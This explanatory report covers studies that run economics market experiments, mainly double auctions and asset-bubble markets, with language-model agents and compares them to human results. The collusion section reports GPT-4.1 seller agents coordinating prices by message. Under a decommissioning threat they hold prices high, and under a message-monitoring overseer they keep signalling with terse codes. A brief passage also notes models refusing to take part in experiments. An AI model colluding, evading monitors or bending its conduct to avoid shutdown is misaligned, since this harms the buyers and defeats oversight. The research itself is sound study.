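# Market experiments from economics as tests of how groups of AI agents behave

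## What are market experiments, and why run them on AI agents?

A market experiment is a small market that a researcher builds in a laboratory to see how prices form. The participants, often students, buy and sell a good that has no use outside the room. The researcher decides what a unit of the good is worth to each participant, sets the rules of trade, and pays them in cash according to how well they do. Economists have run such markets since the mid-twentieth century, along with group games in which, for example, each member chooses how much money to put into a common fund. In the last few years, researchers have started to run the same experiments with AI agents in place of people. An AI agent here is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that receives instructions, a history of play and a set of allowed actions, and chooses an action each round.

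### A market with a known answer

The method owes most to the American economist Vernon Smith. His teacher at Harvard, Edward Chamberlin, had let students haggle in pairs over a fictitious good and took the results as evidence against the textbook model of competition. Smith thought the case against the model would be more convincing in a setting closer to a real market. In experiments published in 1962, he used a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid and an ask meet. Prices came close to the level the model predicted, which supported the model he had meant to refute. The result surprised Smith, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Foundations of Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2002), a background paper on the Nobel prize he shared that year.

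In such an experiment, the researcher can't directly observe what a good is worth to the participants. If the good were chocolate, a high price might result from the trading rules or from the students being hungry. Smith built on an idea of Chamberlin's to address this problem with induced value, in which the experimenter's payment rule determines what the good is worth, regardless of participants' tastes.

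The simplest example has one buyer and one seller. The researcher gives the buyer a card that promises $3.00 for one unit of the good, and gives the seller a card that sets the cost of supplying a unit at $1.00. If they trade at a price *p*, the buyer earns 3 − *p* and the seller earns *p* − 1, which adds up to $2.00 whatever the price. So the researcher knows before they start bargaining that they should trade at a price between $1.00 and $3.00, and that their combined gain would be $2.00. The price they agree on only determines how they split that gain. If they never agree, they lose the $2.00, and the researcher can measure the loss exactly.

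The same calculation works for a larger group. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, recreated one of Smith's designs with eleven buyers and eleven sellers, whose private values and costs run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At a price of $2.00, six buyers have values at or above the price and six sellers have costs at or below it, so the amount buyers want equals the amount sellers offer. Economists call this price and volume the competitive equilibrium. The gaps between value and cost over those six trades sum to $7.50, the most this group can earn in a round. Allocative efficiency is the share of that maximum that the traders earn. If only the four buyers with the highest values and the four sellers with the lowest costs trade, the group earns $7.00, or 93 percent.

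If a participant may buy several units, the card lists a schedule of payments. The researcher pays *R*(*q*) for *q* units, and the buyer keeps *R*(*q*) − *pq*, where *p* is the price per unit. A buyer who wants the most money keeps buying until the payment for one more unit falls to the price, *R*′(*q*) = *p*. The researcher can therefore give a participant any ordinary downward-sloping demand curve by choosing *R*. The method also extends to group games, where a payment table can reward each player for both the money they keep and the amount of a shared good the whole group provides.

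Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, stated the central assumption behind these experiments, which is that people will take more money if they can get it without giving anything up. Smith gave two reasons this might not hold. Trading takes effort, so a participant may pass up a small gain, and experimenters often paid a commission of a few cents per trade to offset this. People may also care what others earn, so experimenters kept each participant's payments private.

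Keeping values and costs private also helps show that trading itself produces the equilibrium. Each trader knows only their own value or cost, so only the researcher can calculate the equilibrium, and if prices reach it, trading must have brought them there. Researchers repeat the rounds, usually with fresh units to trade, because participants need time to learn. Researchers also control the values and the rules separately, so they can hold the values constant and vary the rules. According to the Royal Swedish Academy, when Smith and Charles Plott did this in 1978, prices approached the equilibrium more slowly if traders had to fix a price for a whole period than if they could revise it continuously.

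### From a person to a prompt

In the most literal conversions, putting a language model in a participant's seat takes little more than pasting in the instructions. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) adapts a forecasting experiment that Cars Hommes and colleagues ran on people in 2008. Participants in this market only predict the price of an asset, and a formula turns their predictions into the price. The text that the human subjects read at the start became the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first. The information that people saw on their screens became a new message in each of fifty periods. After six agents replied with their predictions, a program computed the price and everyone's earnings. Predictions could not exceed 1,000, but the human participants learned this only if they tried a higher number, so an agent's instructions mentioned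 the limit only after that agent had tried to exceed it.

Memory takes more design work. A person remembers the last round, but a language model starts each request with only the text it receives, so the researcher has to decide what a participant remembers. Saxena and colleagues gave each agent past prices and its own past predictions as data, along with its last two answers in full. Struski and colleagues wrote out the market history as a running list of sentences, one for each bid or ask, and added a second list of the agent's own offers and their outcomes. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) converted an asset market of thirty periods. Their agents kept two text files, one for plans and one for insights, which they could rewrite each round and read in the next. A human trader could have looked up past prices, but few human subjects would have written themselves strategy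 notes unasked.

The procedure changes too. In the human version of the market that Henning and colleagues ran, each round had four timed screens. People had twenty seconds to place orders on a grid, thirty to set price forecasts with sliders, ten to look at the results, and twenty to choose among lotteries that measured their attitudes to risk. The AI agents instead got a single request covering the first three screens, saw each round's results at the start of the next, and had no lotteries. The researchers argue that merging the screens makes no real difference because no new market information arrives between them. That seems right about information, but the people also worked against a clock and did an unrelated task each round, so differences between the human and AI prices may partly reflect those conditions.

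The answer also has to be in a form that a program can read. All three groups prescribe what an agent may submit, and two of them require JSON, a plain-text format with labelled fields, such as one for the price and another for a short justification. Saxena and colleagues put the justification before the price so that models could reason first. Models do not always comply. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve published experiments on language models, mostly on individual choices, and cite answers in which a model declined to take part because it was an AI. Only four of the twelve studies reported how often answers were invalid, and Wang and colleagues recommend always reporting this figure. They also advise against giving the model a persona, such as that of an undergraduate, unless the research question needs one.

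A market experiment adapted for AI agents cannot keep the cash incentive. A prompt can explain the payment rule and tell the agent to maximize its profit, but the agent will never spend the money, so an instruction takes the place of the payment that motivated people. In 1980, Smith considered a similar case, in which human subjects merely act as if their profits were real. He thought such experiments could be informative but expected the results to depend more on the particular experimenter, subject group and task.

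An experimenter can fill a market with identical AI agents, which is impossible with human participants. In their single-model markets, Henning and colleagues used twenty instances of the same language model, all given the same prompt. They also ran mixed-model markets, with four agents from each of six models.

### Stand-ins for people, or subjects in their own right

Some researchers run market experiments on AI agents to learn about people, hoping that a model can take the place of human participants. Others want to learn about the models themselves.

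Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, make the general case for using language models in place of people. Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues given goals rationally. Horton, Filippas and Manning propose *Homo silicus*, a language model that the researcher endows with money, information and preferences and then places in a scenario. They expect it to resemble a person because it was trained on a vast record of people bargaining, shopping and arguing over prices, along with the published findings of social science. Those findings also raise the worry that a model may simply repeat the results of a study from its training data.

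Horton and colleagues based one of their experiments on a survey that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published in 1986. In the survey, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a storm, and about 82 percent of respondents called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues put the question to the model GPT-4 under six political personas and with four different price rises, and collected 2,400 answers. Steeper rises generally drew harsher judgments, and agents with right-leaning personas were more tolerant of them. The original survey had not varied the size of the rise or the politics of the respondent. The experiments in the paper took minutes and cost very little. Horton and colleagues do not offer the results as evidence about people, which they think still requires human data. They compare the exercise to economic theory, as a cheap way to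 find out which experiments are worth paying for.

In the position paper *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, Henning and Camerer (2026) suggest using AI agents as partners for people in experiments, as substitutes for human subjects, and as assistants that code and summarize data. They favor substitutes partly because people are hard to recruit, get tired, and drop out of long studies, and because ethics rules keep them out of many lifelike situations. Agents would also permit "out-of-this-world" experiments, such as a market that runs for 1,000 periods, or a public project that needs the support of a million participants, whereas the controlled human data come from groups of about ten. They acknowledge that critics have found language models unreliable as simulated people, but reply that researchers fix such flaws within months or years.

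Results from their own market are a problem for that programme. Human traders often drove the price to about three times the asset's true value, while the AI agents mostly traded near that value. Henning and colleagues had concluded in 2025 that nobody should use such agents to pilot human studies. Henning and Camerer now propose adjusting the prompts until the agents trade more like people.

A difference between how agents and people behave is an error to correct if the agents are stand-ins for people, but a finding if the researcher wants to know how language models trade. In the second case, tuning the prompt until the difference disappears would spoil the measurement. Struski and colleagues state this second purpose, writing that "the agents' behavior is the object of study". They contrast their work with traditional agent-based models, computer simulations in which a programmer usually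 writes fixed rules for the traders in order to learn about the economy. They ask whether a market that serves people well also serves language models, a property they call market-institution alignment.

These experiments matter because AI models have begun to act in markets. Saxena and colleagues note that models are increasingly used in finance, both to give advice and to make decisions on their own, and describe them as a new class of participant, distinct from human traders and hand-coded algorithms. For *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic ran a classified-ads marketplace for one week among the staff of its San Francisco office, with its Claude models representing both buyers and sellers.

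An agent that acts for a particular person needs to do more than trade competently. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) argues that such an agent has to reflect that person's preferences and beliefs, and that resembling the average human is not enough. Experiments with induced value don't test this, because the prompt states exactly what the good is worth. This isolates trading skill, but an agent could do perfectly in the experiment and still buy something its owner doesn't want.

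The second purpose concerns how groups of AI agents behave, but much of the evidence comes from studies done for the first. Henning and colleagues, for instance, classified each model's market as rational, human-like or erratic, and their main advice was for experimenters who might replace human subjects with models. The prices they recorded are just as useful for studying the agents themselves, provided the prompt did not steer the agents towards human behavior.

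### The attraction, and three yardsticks

Struski and colleagues argue that many economic benchmarks for AI agents depend on very specific design decisions, which makes the scores hard to interpret, and that studies of groups of agents often rest on qualitative impressions. A double auction, by contrast, has an equilibrium price and a maximum gain that experimenters can calculate beforehand. This gives them an exact prediction of where the market should end up, but not of how traders who know only their own values would get there or how long they should take.

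Economists have used these designs with human participants for decades, so there are human results to compare with those of AI agents. The human results vary in quality. Struski and colleagues take their human figures from a single experiment in Smith's 1962 article, whereas Henning and colleagues ran nineteen human markets of their own under nearly the same conditions as their AI markets.

Repeating a market experiment costs less with AI agents than with people, who must be recruited and paid. Repetition matters because a language model's answers are partly random, so a single run may be misleading. Struski and colleagues ran their market ten times for each of three models from a laptop, with the models running on their providers' computers. Saxena and colleagues tested fifteen models.

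Finally, market experiments measure group outcomes. Smith designed his first experiments to study market results, and no single trader chooses the market price or the total gain. Holding out for another ten cents may be sensible for one seller but ruinous for the market if every seller does it, and testing one model at a time would not reveal that.

We can judge what a group of agents does by three obvious standards. The first is how close the market comes to the price that theory predicts, which is either the equilibrium price or the calculable value of an asset. The second is how closely prices, trades or contributions match those of people in an experiment with the same design. The third is group welfare, meaning how much of the available gain the participants collect in total. A market can do well on one standard and badly on another. For example, when people misprice an asset, AI agents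 that price it correctly do well on the first standard but badly on the second.

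## Do AI traders find the competitive price in a double auction?

In a double auction, people who know only what a good is worth to themselves will trade close to the equilibrium price after a few rounds. Economists have seen this so often that it makes a demanding first test for AI agents. In experiments so far, AI agents have traded near the equilibrium price without reliably settling on it, and many have missed profitable trades. It is less clear how much of this is due to the agents and how much to the way researchers set up the test.

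### Smith's classroom market

Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, reported ten main tests, most of them with second- and third-year university students during a class. The first was the market that Struski and colleagues later recreated. It had eleven buyers, each with a card showing a value, and eleven sellers, each with a card showing a cost. Both values and costs ranged from $0.75 to $3.25. Any trader could raise a hand and call out an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. The two then sat out until the next period. When offers stopped leading to trades, the experimenter called for final offers once or twice, closed the market, and then reopened it with the same cards and new units to trade.

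Theory predicted six trades at $2.00. The students made five trades in the first period, at an average price of $1.80, and six in the fifth, at an average of $2.03. They came this close to the prediction without being paid. Smith only asked them to think of the difference between the number on their card and the trade price as profit, and he paid cash in a later experiment.

To track how closely prices approached equilibrium, Smith calculated a "coefficient of convergence" for each period, which Struski and colleagues call price dispersion:

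α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀

Here P₀ is the equilibrium price, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of trade prices around P₀ rather than around their own average. If the equilibrium price were $2.00 and every trade took place at $2.20, α would be 10 even though the prices were identical, because each would be 20 cents too high. In Smith's first test, α fell from 11.8 to 3.5 by the fifth period, when a typical trade was about seven cents away from the $2.00 equilibrium.

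Dispersion measures only completed trades, so a market can score well even if hardly anyone trades. Allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains that the traders earn, falls when traders miss trades that would have produced gains.

The maximum gain in Smith's first test is $7.50. Matching the highest value with the lowest cost, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, gives six trades with gains of $2.50, $2.00, $1.50, $1.00, $0.50 and zero. The sixth trade, between a buyer and a seller who both hold $2.00 cards, adds nothing, so a market can be fully efficient with only five trades. More trades can also mean a smaller total gain. Smith pointed out that all eleven buyers could trade if each bought from the seller whose card showed the same number, but the total gain would then be zero.

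Smith didn't report efficiency, but we can work it out for the last period. His table lists six trades, and none involved a buyer with a value below $2.00 or a seller with a cost above $2.00. So the right six buyers and six sellers traded, and efficiency was 100 percent.

Later experiments have confirmed the human result on a much larger scale. Ikica, Jantschgi and colleagues (2023), in *Competitive Market Behavior*, ran 104 markets with more than 1,700 participants and found that the markets converged to equilibrium after a handful of periods. Early prices were typically below equilibrium, which Ikica and colleagues attribute partly to buyers bargaining more aggressively than sellers at first. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade*, which draws on 2,000 classroom experiments, also found that double auctions give highly reproducible results close to the predicted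 prices and quantities.

### Three models in the same market

Struski and colleagues ran this market with AI agents using the March 2026 versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every agent in a market used the same model, and each run had five rounds. At each turn, a program randomly picked one agent that had not yet traded and asked whether it would make an offer. A bid had to beat the best bid so far. If it reached the best ask, the two agents traded immediately at the asking price. Otherwise, it became the new best bid. Asks worked the same way in reverse. A round lasted at most 300 turns.

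The figures for AI agents in the table are averages over ten runs, while those for Smith's students come from a single session.

| Traders | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | $2.13 | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | $1.82 | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | $2.24 | 4.1 | 72% |
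| Smith's students | 11.8 | 3.5 | $2.03 | 6 | 100% |

None of the three models converged fully. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, and its dispersion fell in every round but one. Even so, a typical trade in its last round was about 23 cents from $2.00, more than three times as far as for the students. Dispersion in the GPT-5.4 markets moved up and down and ended somewhat lower than it began. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro markets, it ended higher than it began, at the equivalent of 56 cents.

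Average prices in the last round were all within 25 cents of equilibrium, which is one step between values on the cards. The markets fell further short on efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders collected. It ranged from 36 percent, for GPT-5.4 in its fourth round, to 91 percent, for GPT-5.4 mini in its fifth. Zero-intelligence traders, programs that bid at random within their budgets, can collect nearly all the gains in a double auction.

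In the round with 36 percent efficiency, the GPT-5.4 agents averaged 2.2 trades. Two trades between the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs would have earned $4.50, or 60 percent of the maximum. So the agents earned less than they could have both because too few of them traded and because those that did were often not the ones with the most to gain. The GPT-5.4 mini agents sometimes traded too much. They averaged 6.2 trades, so some runs must have had at least seven, and a seventh trade must include a buyer or seller that an efficient market would leave out.

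The smallest model did best, which surprised Struski and colleagues. They had not designed the experiment to test the effect of size, and they do not claim that smaller models generally make better traders. The ranking of the other two models depends on the measure. In the last round, GPT-5.4's prices were closer to equilibrium than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but GPT-5.4 realized less of the available gain.

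### One cent at a time

Small price improvements explain most of the missing trades. When an agent improved on the best offer, it usually did so by one cent, the smallest step available. This keeps almost all of the agent's potential profit and makes its offer the best one, but another agent can then beat it by one more cent. If the best bid is $1.00 and the best ask is $3.00, closing the gap a cent at a time takes about 200 offers, or two-thirds of a round, before anyone trades.

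An agent can trade at any time by accepting the other side's best offer, and the models differed in how readily they did so. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents accepted when the gap between the best bid and the best ask still averaged about 50 cents. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap had almost disappeared, which is why their markets had the fewest trades.

GPT-5.4 mini gave way more readily as a buyer than as a seller. Over 90 percent of the sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, while nearly 40 percent of the buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents. Buyers also accepted asks that were, on average, about 25 cents above the best bid, while sellers mostly waited for the gap to close. Supply and demand are mirror images in this market, so the difference must come from the model. The buyers' willingness to give way probably explains both why trades went through and why prices stayed above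 $2.00. In the human markets of Ikica and colleagues, buyers were the tougher side at first, and prices started below the competitive price.

The first offer in a run also strongly influenced the offers that followed. Agents on the same side had to beat it, so they predictably stayed near it. Agents on the other side could open at any price, but their opening offers still clustered according to what they had seen. GPT-5.4 was an extreme case. With one exception, its agents on the side that moved second opened exactly at their own limit, so a buyer with a $2.50 card would bid $2.50 and give up its whole profit before any bargaining. A seller who accepted such a bid would make a large profit, but GPT-5.4 agents seldom accepted any offer until the gap between bids and asks had closed.

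Struski and colleagues could read the written reasoning of only one of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its reasoning used more words about strategy and maximizing, such as "position" and "increment", when it was making small improvements, and more words such as "immediate", "secure" and "guarantee" when it accepted an offer. This fits the idea that agents pursue profit early in a round and a completed trade later. Struski and colleagues treat the evidence as only suggestive, since a model's written reasoning need not reflect what drives its choices.

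### Was the comparison with people fair?

The agents may have run out of turns. With 22 agents and 300 turns, each had about 14 chances on average to make an offer, which is not many for a trader that changes its price by one cent at a time. Struski and colleagues accept that a higher limit might have produced more trades, but they argue that speed matters in itself, because a market that takes longer to reach equilibrium loses more of the gains from trade on the way and gives a less reliable price.

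That doesn't show that AI agents are slower than people, though it is a reasonable point about markets. Smith's periods lasted five to ten minutes, and in his first eight tests he couldn't record offers that nobody accepted, so we don't know how many offers his students needed. The students also heard a call for final offers before the market closed. The AI agents knew that orders were limited but not what the limit was, which made it harder to judge whether to hold out for another cent. They could have guessed the limit in later rounds, because the market history numbered the turns.

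The instructions also differed. Smith told buyers that they would rather pay the full price on their card than go without, and told sellers the equivalent. The AI agents' task was to buy at the lowest possible price, or sell at the highest, and to maximize profit. A missed trade earns nothing, so an agent that reasoned carefully would avoid one, but the prompt emphasizes price and doesn't state this. The agents may therefore have taken some of their one-cent steps because they were following the wording, which we could test with runs that use Smith's wording. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because all three models received the same prompt and behaved quite differently, and GPT-5.4 agents that opened at their own limit were hardly seeking the best possible price.

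The human baseline is also weak because it is a single session. In the last period of Smith's ten main tests, dispersion ranged from 0.6 to 13.2, a range that includes GPT-5.4 mini's 11.7. But those tests used different supply and demand schedules, and the 13.2 came after only three periods, so it is safer to compare trends. Dispersion was lower at the end than at the start in all ten of Smith's tests, and the large study by Ikica and colleagues suggests a similar trend. Human markets can also start badly. Asikis and Nax (2026) analyze the data from that study in *An 'Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency* and mention markets with very few or no trades in the first round. The GPT-5.4 markets were unusual because they were still missing so many trades in the fourth and fifth rounds.

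Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, had earlier used GPT-4 in the same market, with very different trading volumes. They recorded every price an agent posted and matched a bid with an ask whenever the two crossed, whereas in the market of Struski and colleagues an offer had no effect unless it improved on the best one. Jia and Yuan also set no fixed limit on turns. They closed a round after three final-call reminders had produced no new prices, which is closer to what Smith did.

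Jia and Yuan's agents made five or six trades in every round, at average prices between $2.02 and $2.20. Dispersion was 4.2 in the first round, then 20.0, 11.3, 11.8 and 2.7. Because prices fluctuated and did not approach equilibrium steadily, Jia and Yuan concluded that language models cannot reach it. I don't think the data support that conclusion.

In the last round, their agents' prices were closer to equilibrium than those of Smith's students, but one session isn't enough to tell whether that was convergence or luck. Jia and Yuan also argue that language models don't adjust from one round to the next, but the falling dispersion of GPT-5.4 mini's prices is evidence against this as a general claim. The nearly complete trading volume suggests that the rules for matching offers and closing a round matter a great deal. The two studies also used different models, so confirming this would require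 testing the same model under both sets of rules.

### High prices and collusion

Collusion is harder to detect if AI agents don't reliably reach the competitive price when they act independently. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied a market with five sellers, each with a cost of $80, and five buyers, each with a value of $100. Each agent could trade one lot of an unspecified metal per round, for 30 rounds. At the end of each round, a program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each price halfway between the two. In the basic version, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers.

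Agrawal and colleagues define collusion as coordination combined with prices above $90. To measure coordination, they had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, read each seller's reasoning, but not its messages, and score it from 1 to 4. Coordination could be open or tacit, and one possible sign of tacit coordination was a seller lowering its ask by a single cent while the market was at a standstill. The scores were very consistent when the model judged the same rounds ten times, but this doesn't show that they were accurate, and Agrawal and colleagues report no check against human judges.

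When sellers running on GPT-4.1 could send messages, they had higher coordination scores, and their asks stayed above $90 and became more alike. One urged the others, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now". Without messages, asks were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds. The effect on the prices buyers paid is less certain. They averaged $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap.

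Pressure from a chief executive or an overseer had a larger effect. In one version, the company's chief executive told sellers in a message that management was tracking their average price and would decommission them if their margins were too thin. The average trade price rose to $96.26. In another version, an overseer read the sellers' messages and could limit them to five characters if it found serious collusion. The average fell to $86.24, although some sellers kept trying to coordinate with messages such as "wait" or a downward arrow. With both the threat and the overseer, the average was $96.16.

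Despite high prices, the sellers together earned only about $451 with messages and $613 without, though the second figure varied widely between sessions. Dividing these totals by the average profit per trade suggests roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. Under the chief executive's threat, the same calculation gives about 23. Each trade creates a gain of $20, so the group as a whole lost far more from missed trades than the sellers could have earned through higher prices.

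Struski and colleagues object to reading high prices as evidence of collusion. This assumes that agents who aren't colluding would end up at the competitive price, but their own agents often did not, even though they couldn't send messages. Similarly, they argue that one-cent reductions, the most common kind of improvement in their markets, may be signals to other sellers but are also the cheapest way for a competing seller to get to the front of the queue.

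Using $90 as the competitive price adds to the difficulty. At any price between $80 and $100, five buyers want to buy and five sellers want to sell, so every price in that range is an equilibrium by the usual definition. The midpoint is the price that splits the gain equally. At $96 the sellers take most of the gain, but that price is still an equilibrium. Adding a sixth seller would make the test more precise, because competition should then push the price down to $80.

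In human markets, prices can stay high even when sellers don't conspire. In Smith's fourth test, every seller had a cost of $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price, so they would have made no profit by selling at that price. Prices settled about 20 cents higher and stayed up even after Smith reduced demand. When he repeated the design with cash payments, including five cents for completing any trade, prices reached equilibrium by the second period. Apparently the sellers had been reluctant to trade for no profit. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* found that market power, the ability of individual traders to influence the price, also consistently moved prices away from equilibrium in markets with human traders.

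These objections weaken any comparison between an observed price and a theoretical one. They matter less for the comparison between sellers with and without messages, because both groups used the same model and trading rules, and any general failure to converge should affect both. That comparison and the messages themselves are good evidence that GPT-4.1 sellers try to coordinate when they can communicate, but weaker evidence that they succeed in making buyers pay more.

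The $96 price under the chief executive's threat is the most ambiguous result. A seller who expects to be shut down for accepting thin margins has reason to hold out for a high price whatever the others do. Agrawal and colleagues note that the threat may have made sellers reluctant to lower prices even without collusion. Giving the same threat to sellers who can't message each other would show how much of the price increase depends on communication.

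## Do AI traders produce price bubbles when the asset's value can be calculated?

In Smith's double auctions, each unit of the good disappears at the end of the round, so nobody can buy one to resell later. A share lasts longer, so a trader may pay more than it is worth, hoping to resell it for even more. Economists call a long period of prices far above an asset's value a bubble. Bubbles are hard to identify in real stock markets because nobody knows for certain what the shares are worth. In the laboratory, the experimenter fixes the dividends so that anyone can calculate the value, yet people still produce bubbles. AI agents have generally stayed closer to the calculated value than people do, but results vary greatly between models, and two studies of almost the same market reached opposite headline conclusions.

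### A share that loses value on schedule

Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published the original design in 1988. Traders start with cash and a few shares and can trade for a fixed number of periods. At the end of each period, every share pays a dividend drawn at random from a list that all the traders know. After the last dividend, the shares are worthless.

Luengo, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Communication in Asset Market Experiments*, ran the standard version, which lasts 15 periods. The dividend is 0, 8, 28 or 60 francs (the laboratory currency) with equal probability, so it averages 24. A trader who holds a share from period *t* to the end collects 16 − *t* dividends. The fundamental value, meaning what the share is worth given the payments still to come, is therefore

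FVₜ = 24 × (16 − *t*)

In period *t*, a share's remaining dividends are worth 24 × (16 − *t*) francs on average, which is 360 francs in period 1, 336 in period 2, and 24 in period 15. The most they can pay is 60 × (16 − *t*) francs. In period 11, for example, five dividends remain, worth 120 francs on average and 300 at most. Someone who pays 310 francs for a share in that period will lose money unless they can resell it.

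People regularly pay such prices. In *Nonspeculative Bubbles Revisited* (Tucker and Xu, 2024), five ordinary markets of this type had average prices above fundamental value in every period, and above the ceiling in the last third of the market. In many other experiments, prices start below fundamental value, climb past it, and stay high while the value falls. They then crash in the last few periods, when traders can see that the dividends are about to run out.

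### Speculation, confusion and experience

Smith, Suchanek and Williams suspected that traders were speculating. Even a trader who understands the asset's value may overpay if they doubt that everyone else does, because they might later resell to a less careful buyer. In 2001, Lei, Noussair and Plott tested this by making resale impossible. Some participants started with only cash and could only buy, while the others started with only shares and could only sell. Bubbles still formed, which suggested that mistakes and confusion were at least part of the cause.

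Lei, Noussair and Plott had run only three markets of this kind, so Tucker and Xu ran nine. Prices were about as far from fundamental value as in their ordinary markets, and from period 7 on, the average price was above the ceiling. Even so, Tucker and Xu doubt that confusion explains these prices. A buyer who has cash and no shares can do nothing in the experiment except buy, and every trade leaves fewer shares for the remaining buyers. They point to another of their experiments, in which bubbles largely disappeared when they removed only the motive to speculate.

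Confusion probably still contributes to bubbles. Luengo and colleagues cite several studies that link it to mispricing, and a share that loses value on a fixed schedule is unlike most shares participants will have heard of. But the evidence does not show how much of a typical bubble comes from people who misunderstand the value and how much from people who understand it and hope to resell.

Experience has a clearer effect. When the same people trade in the same market again, the bubble usually shrinks, and after a few repetitions it often disappears. *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?* (Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that experience reduces bubbles in a replication with 166 new markets and 1,544 participants. It also confirmed that cognitive skills help explain who trades successfully.

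Huber and colleagues also retested 17 claims from four prominent studies on traders' reflection, excitement, gender and self-control. Only three of the 14 results that had originally been statistically significant replicated, and the average effect was 2.9 percent of the original size. The claims were meant to explain why some markets have larger bubbles than others, so these failures do not cast doubt on the basic pattern of bubbles in human markets. They do weaken one explanation for calm AI markets, that language models don't get excited, because the evidence that excitement enlarges bubbles among people did not replicate.

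### The constant-value version

The two main studies of AI agents use a share whose value never changes. It pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 units of cash with equal probability, for an average of 0.7, and cash earns 5 percent interest per period. After the last period, the experimenter buys back every share for 14.

Suppose a trader buys a share for *P* in the last period. They can expect to end up with a dividend of 0.7 and a payment of 14. If they keep the cash instead, it grows to 1.05*P*. The two choices are equally good when

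*P* = (0.7 + 14) / 1.05 = 14

So the share is worth 14 in the last period. It is also worth 14 in every earlier period, because a buyer can expect a dividend of 0.7 and a share that will be worth 14 one period later. Holding 14 in cash earns the same 0.7 in interest. If the price rises to 28, the expected dividend is only 2.5 percent of the price, half the interest rate on cash, so the buyer has to resell at a higher price to do better than holding cash.

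Economists developed the constant-value market for human participants in the 2000s because it makes bubbles easy to identify. The asset's value stays flat, so any lasting rise in price above it is mispricing. Researchers often present AI results from this market as replications of the 1988 findings, but the 1988 market used an asset whose value declined over time. A search found no published run of that declining-value market with AI agents.

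The constant-value market with interest seems to be the harder one for people. Luengo and colleagues compared three designs in 72 markets with 576 participants, and measured mispricing as the average gap between price and value, divided by the average value. In markets without a chat function, mispricing was 0.34 for a declining value, 0.61 for a constant value without interest, and 1.00 for a constant value with interest, which means prices in that design were off by the full value of the share on average. Their markets used different numbers and a double auction, so the figures don't carry over exactly to the AI markets, but they suggest that the task given to AI traders is not easy by human standards.

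The constant-value market may be easier for a language model than the declining-value market. The instructions give the buyback price as 14, which is also the correct price in every period, so an agent can price the share correctly by repeating a number from the prompt. In the declining-value market, it would have to calculate a new value each period. Good results in the constant-value market therefore don't show whether an agent would price a share correctly when its value changes.

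The constant-value market also gives traders plenty of cash to bid prices above fundamental value. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares, together worth 156 at fundamental value. Over 30 periods, interest and dividends raise this to about 674 on average, of which 618 is cash. Cash per share thus rises about sixfold while the share's value stays at 14. Tucker and Xu cite several studies in which more cash relative to shares led to greater mispricing.

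Trading cannot make the group richer, because shares pay the same and cash earns the same interest no matter who holds them. Group welfare therefore doesn't help in judging these markets. A bubble only moves money from traders who buy at high prices and are left holding the shares to the traders who sold to them.

### Six models and nineteen human markets

Henning and colleagues first posted their results in February 2025. They ran three single-model markets for each of six models and compared them with their 19 human markets. All were call markets, in which a program collects the orders for a round and executes them together at the price that lets the most shares change hands.

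They measured mispricing as the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gap between the price and the fundamental value of 14. Its square root gives a typical distance from that value in units of cash. They also calculated how closely each model's prices moved with the average human price, and sorted the models into rational, human-like and erratic groups. The table gives the results from the early 2025 version of the study.

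| Traders | Mean squared error | Typical distance from 14 | Correlation with human prices | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.7 | 0.00 | Rational |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.05 | Rational |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.10 | 1.8 | −0.40 | Erratic |
| Mistral Large | 5.69 | 2.4 | −0.11 | Human-like |
| Grok-2 | 17.33 | 4.2 | 0.56 | Human-like |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.37 | 5.1 | 0.49 | Human-like |
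| People | 429.80 | 20.7 | | |

Henning and colleagues described this as "textbook-rational" behavior with only a muted tendency towards bubbles, yet they classed three of the six models as closest to people. Both descriptions are defensible because the categories refer to the shape of the price path, not its size. Grok-2's prices rose and then crashed, as human prices often do. GPT-3.5's rose steadily and never came back down. Mistral Large's formed a small bubble and then crashed to below 14, which explains their negative correlation with the human average. But even GPT-3.5's typical error was only about a quarter of the human one.

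Agents running Gemini 1.5 Pro, the erratic model, instead sold shares far below their value early on, in one case at 7, and bid the price back up as the buyback approached. A buyer at 7 would earn an average dividend of 10 percent, twice the interest on cash, and double their money at the buyback. Henning and colleagues suggest that the model may not have understood the task.

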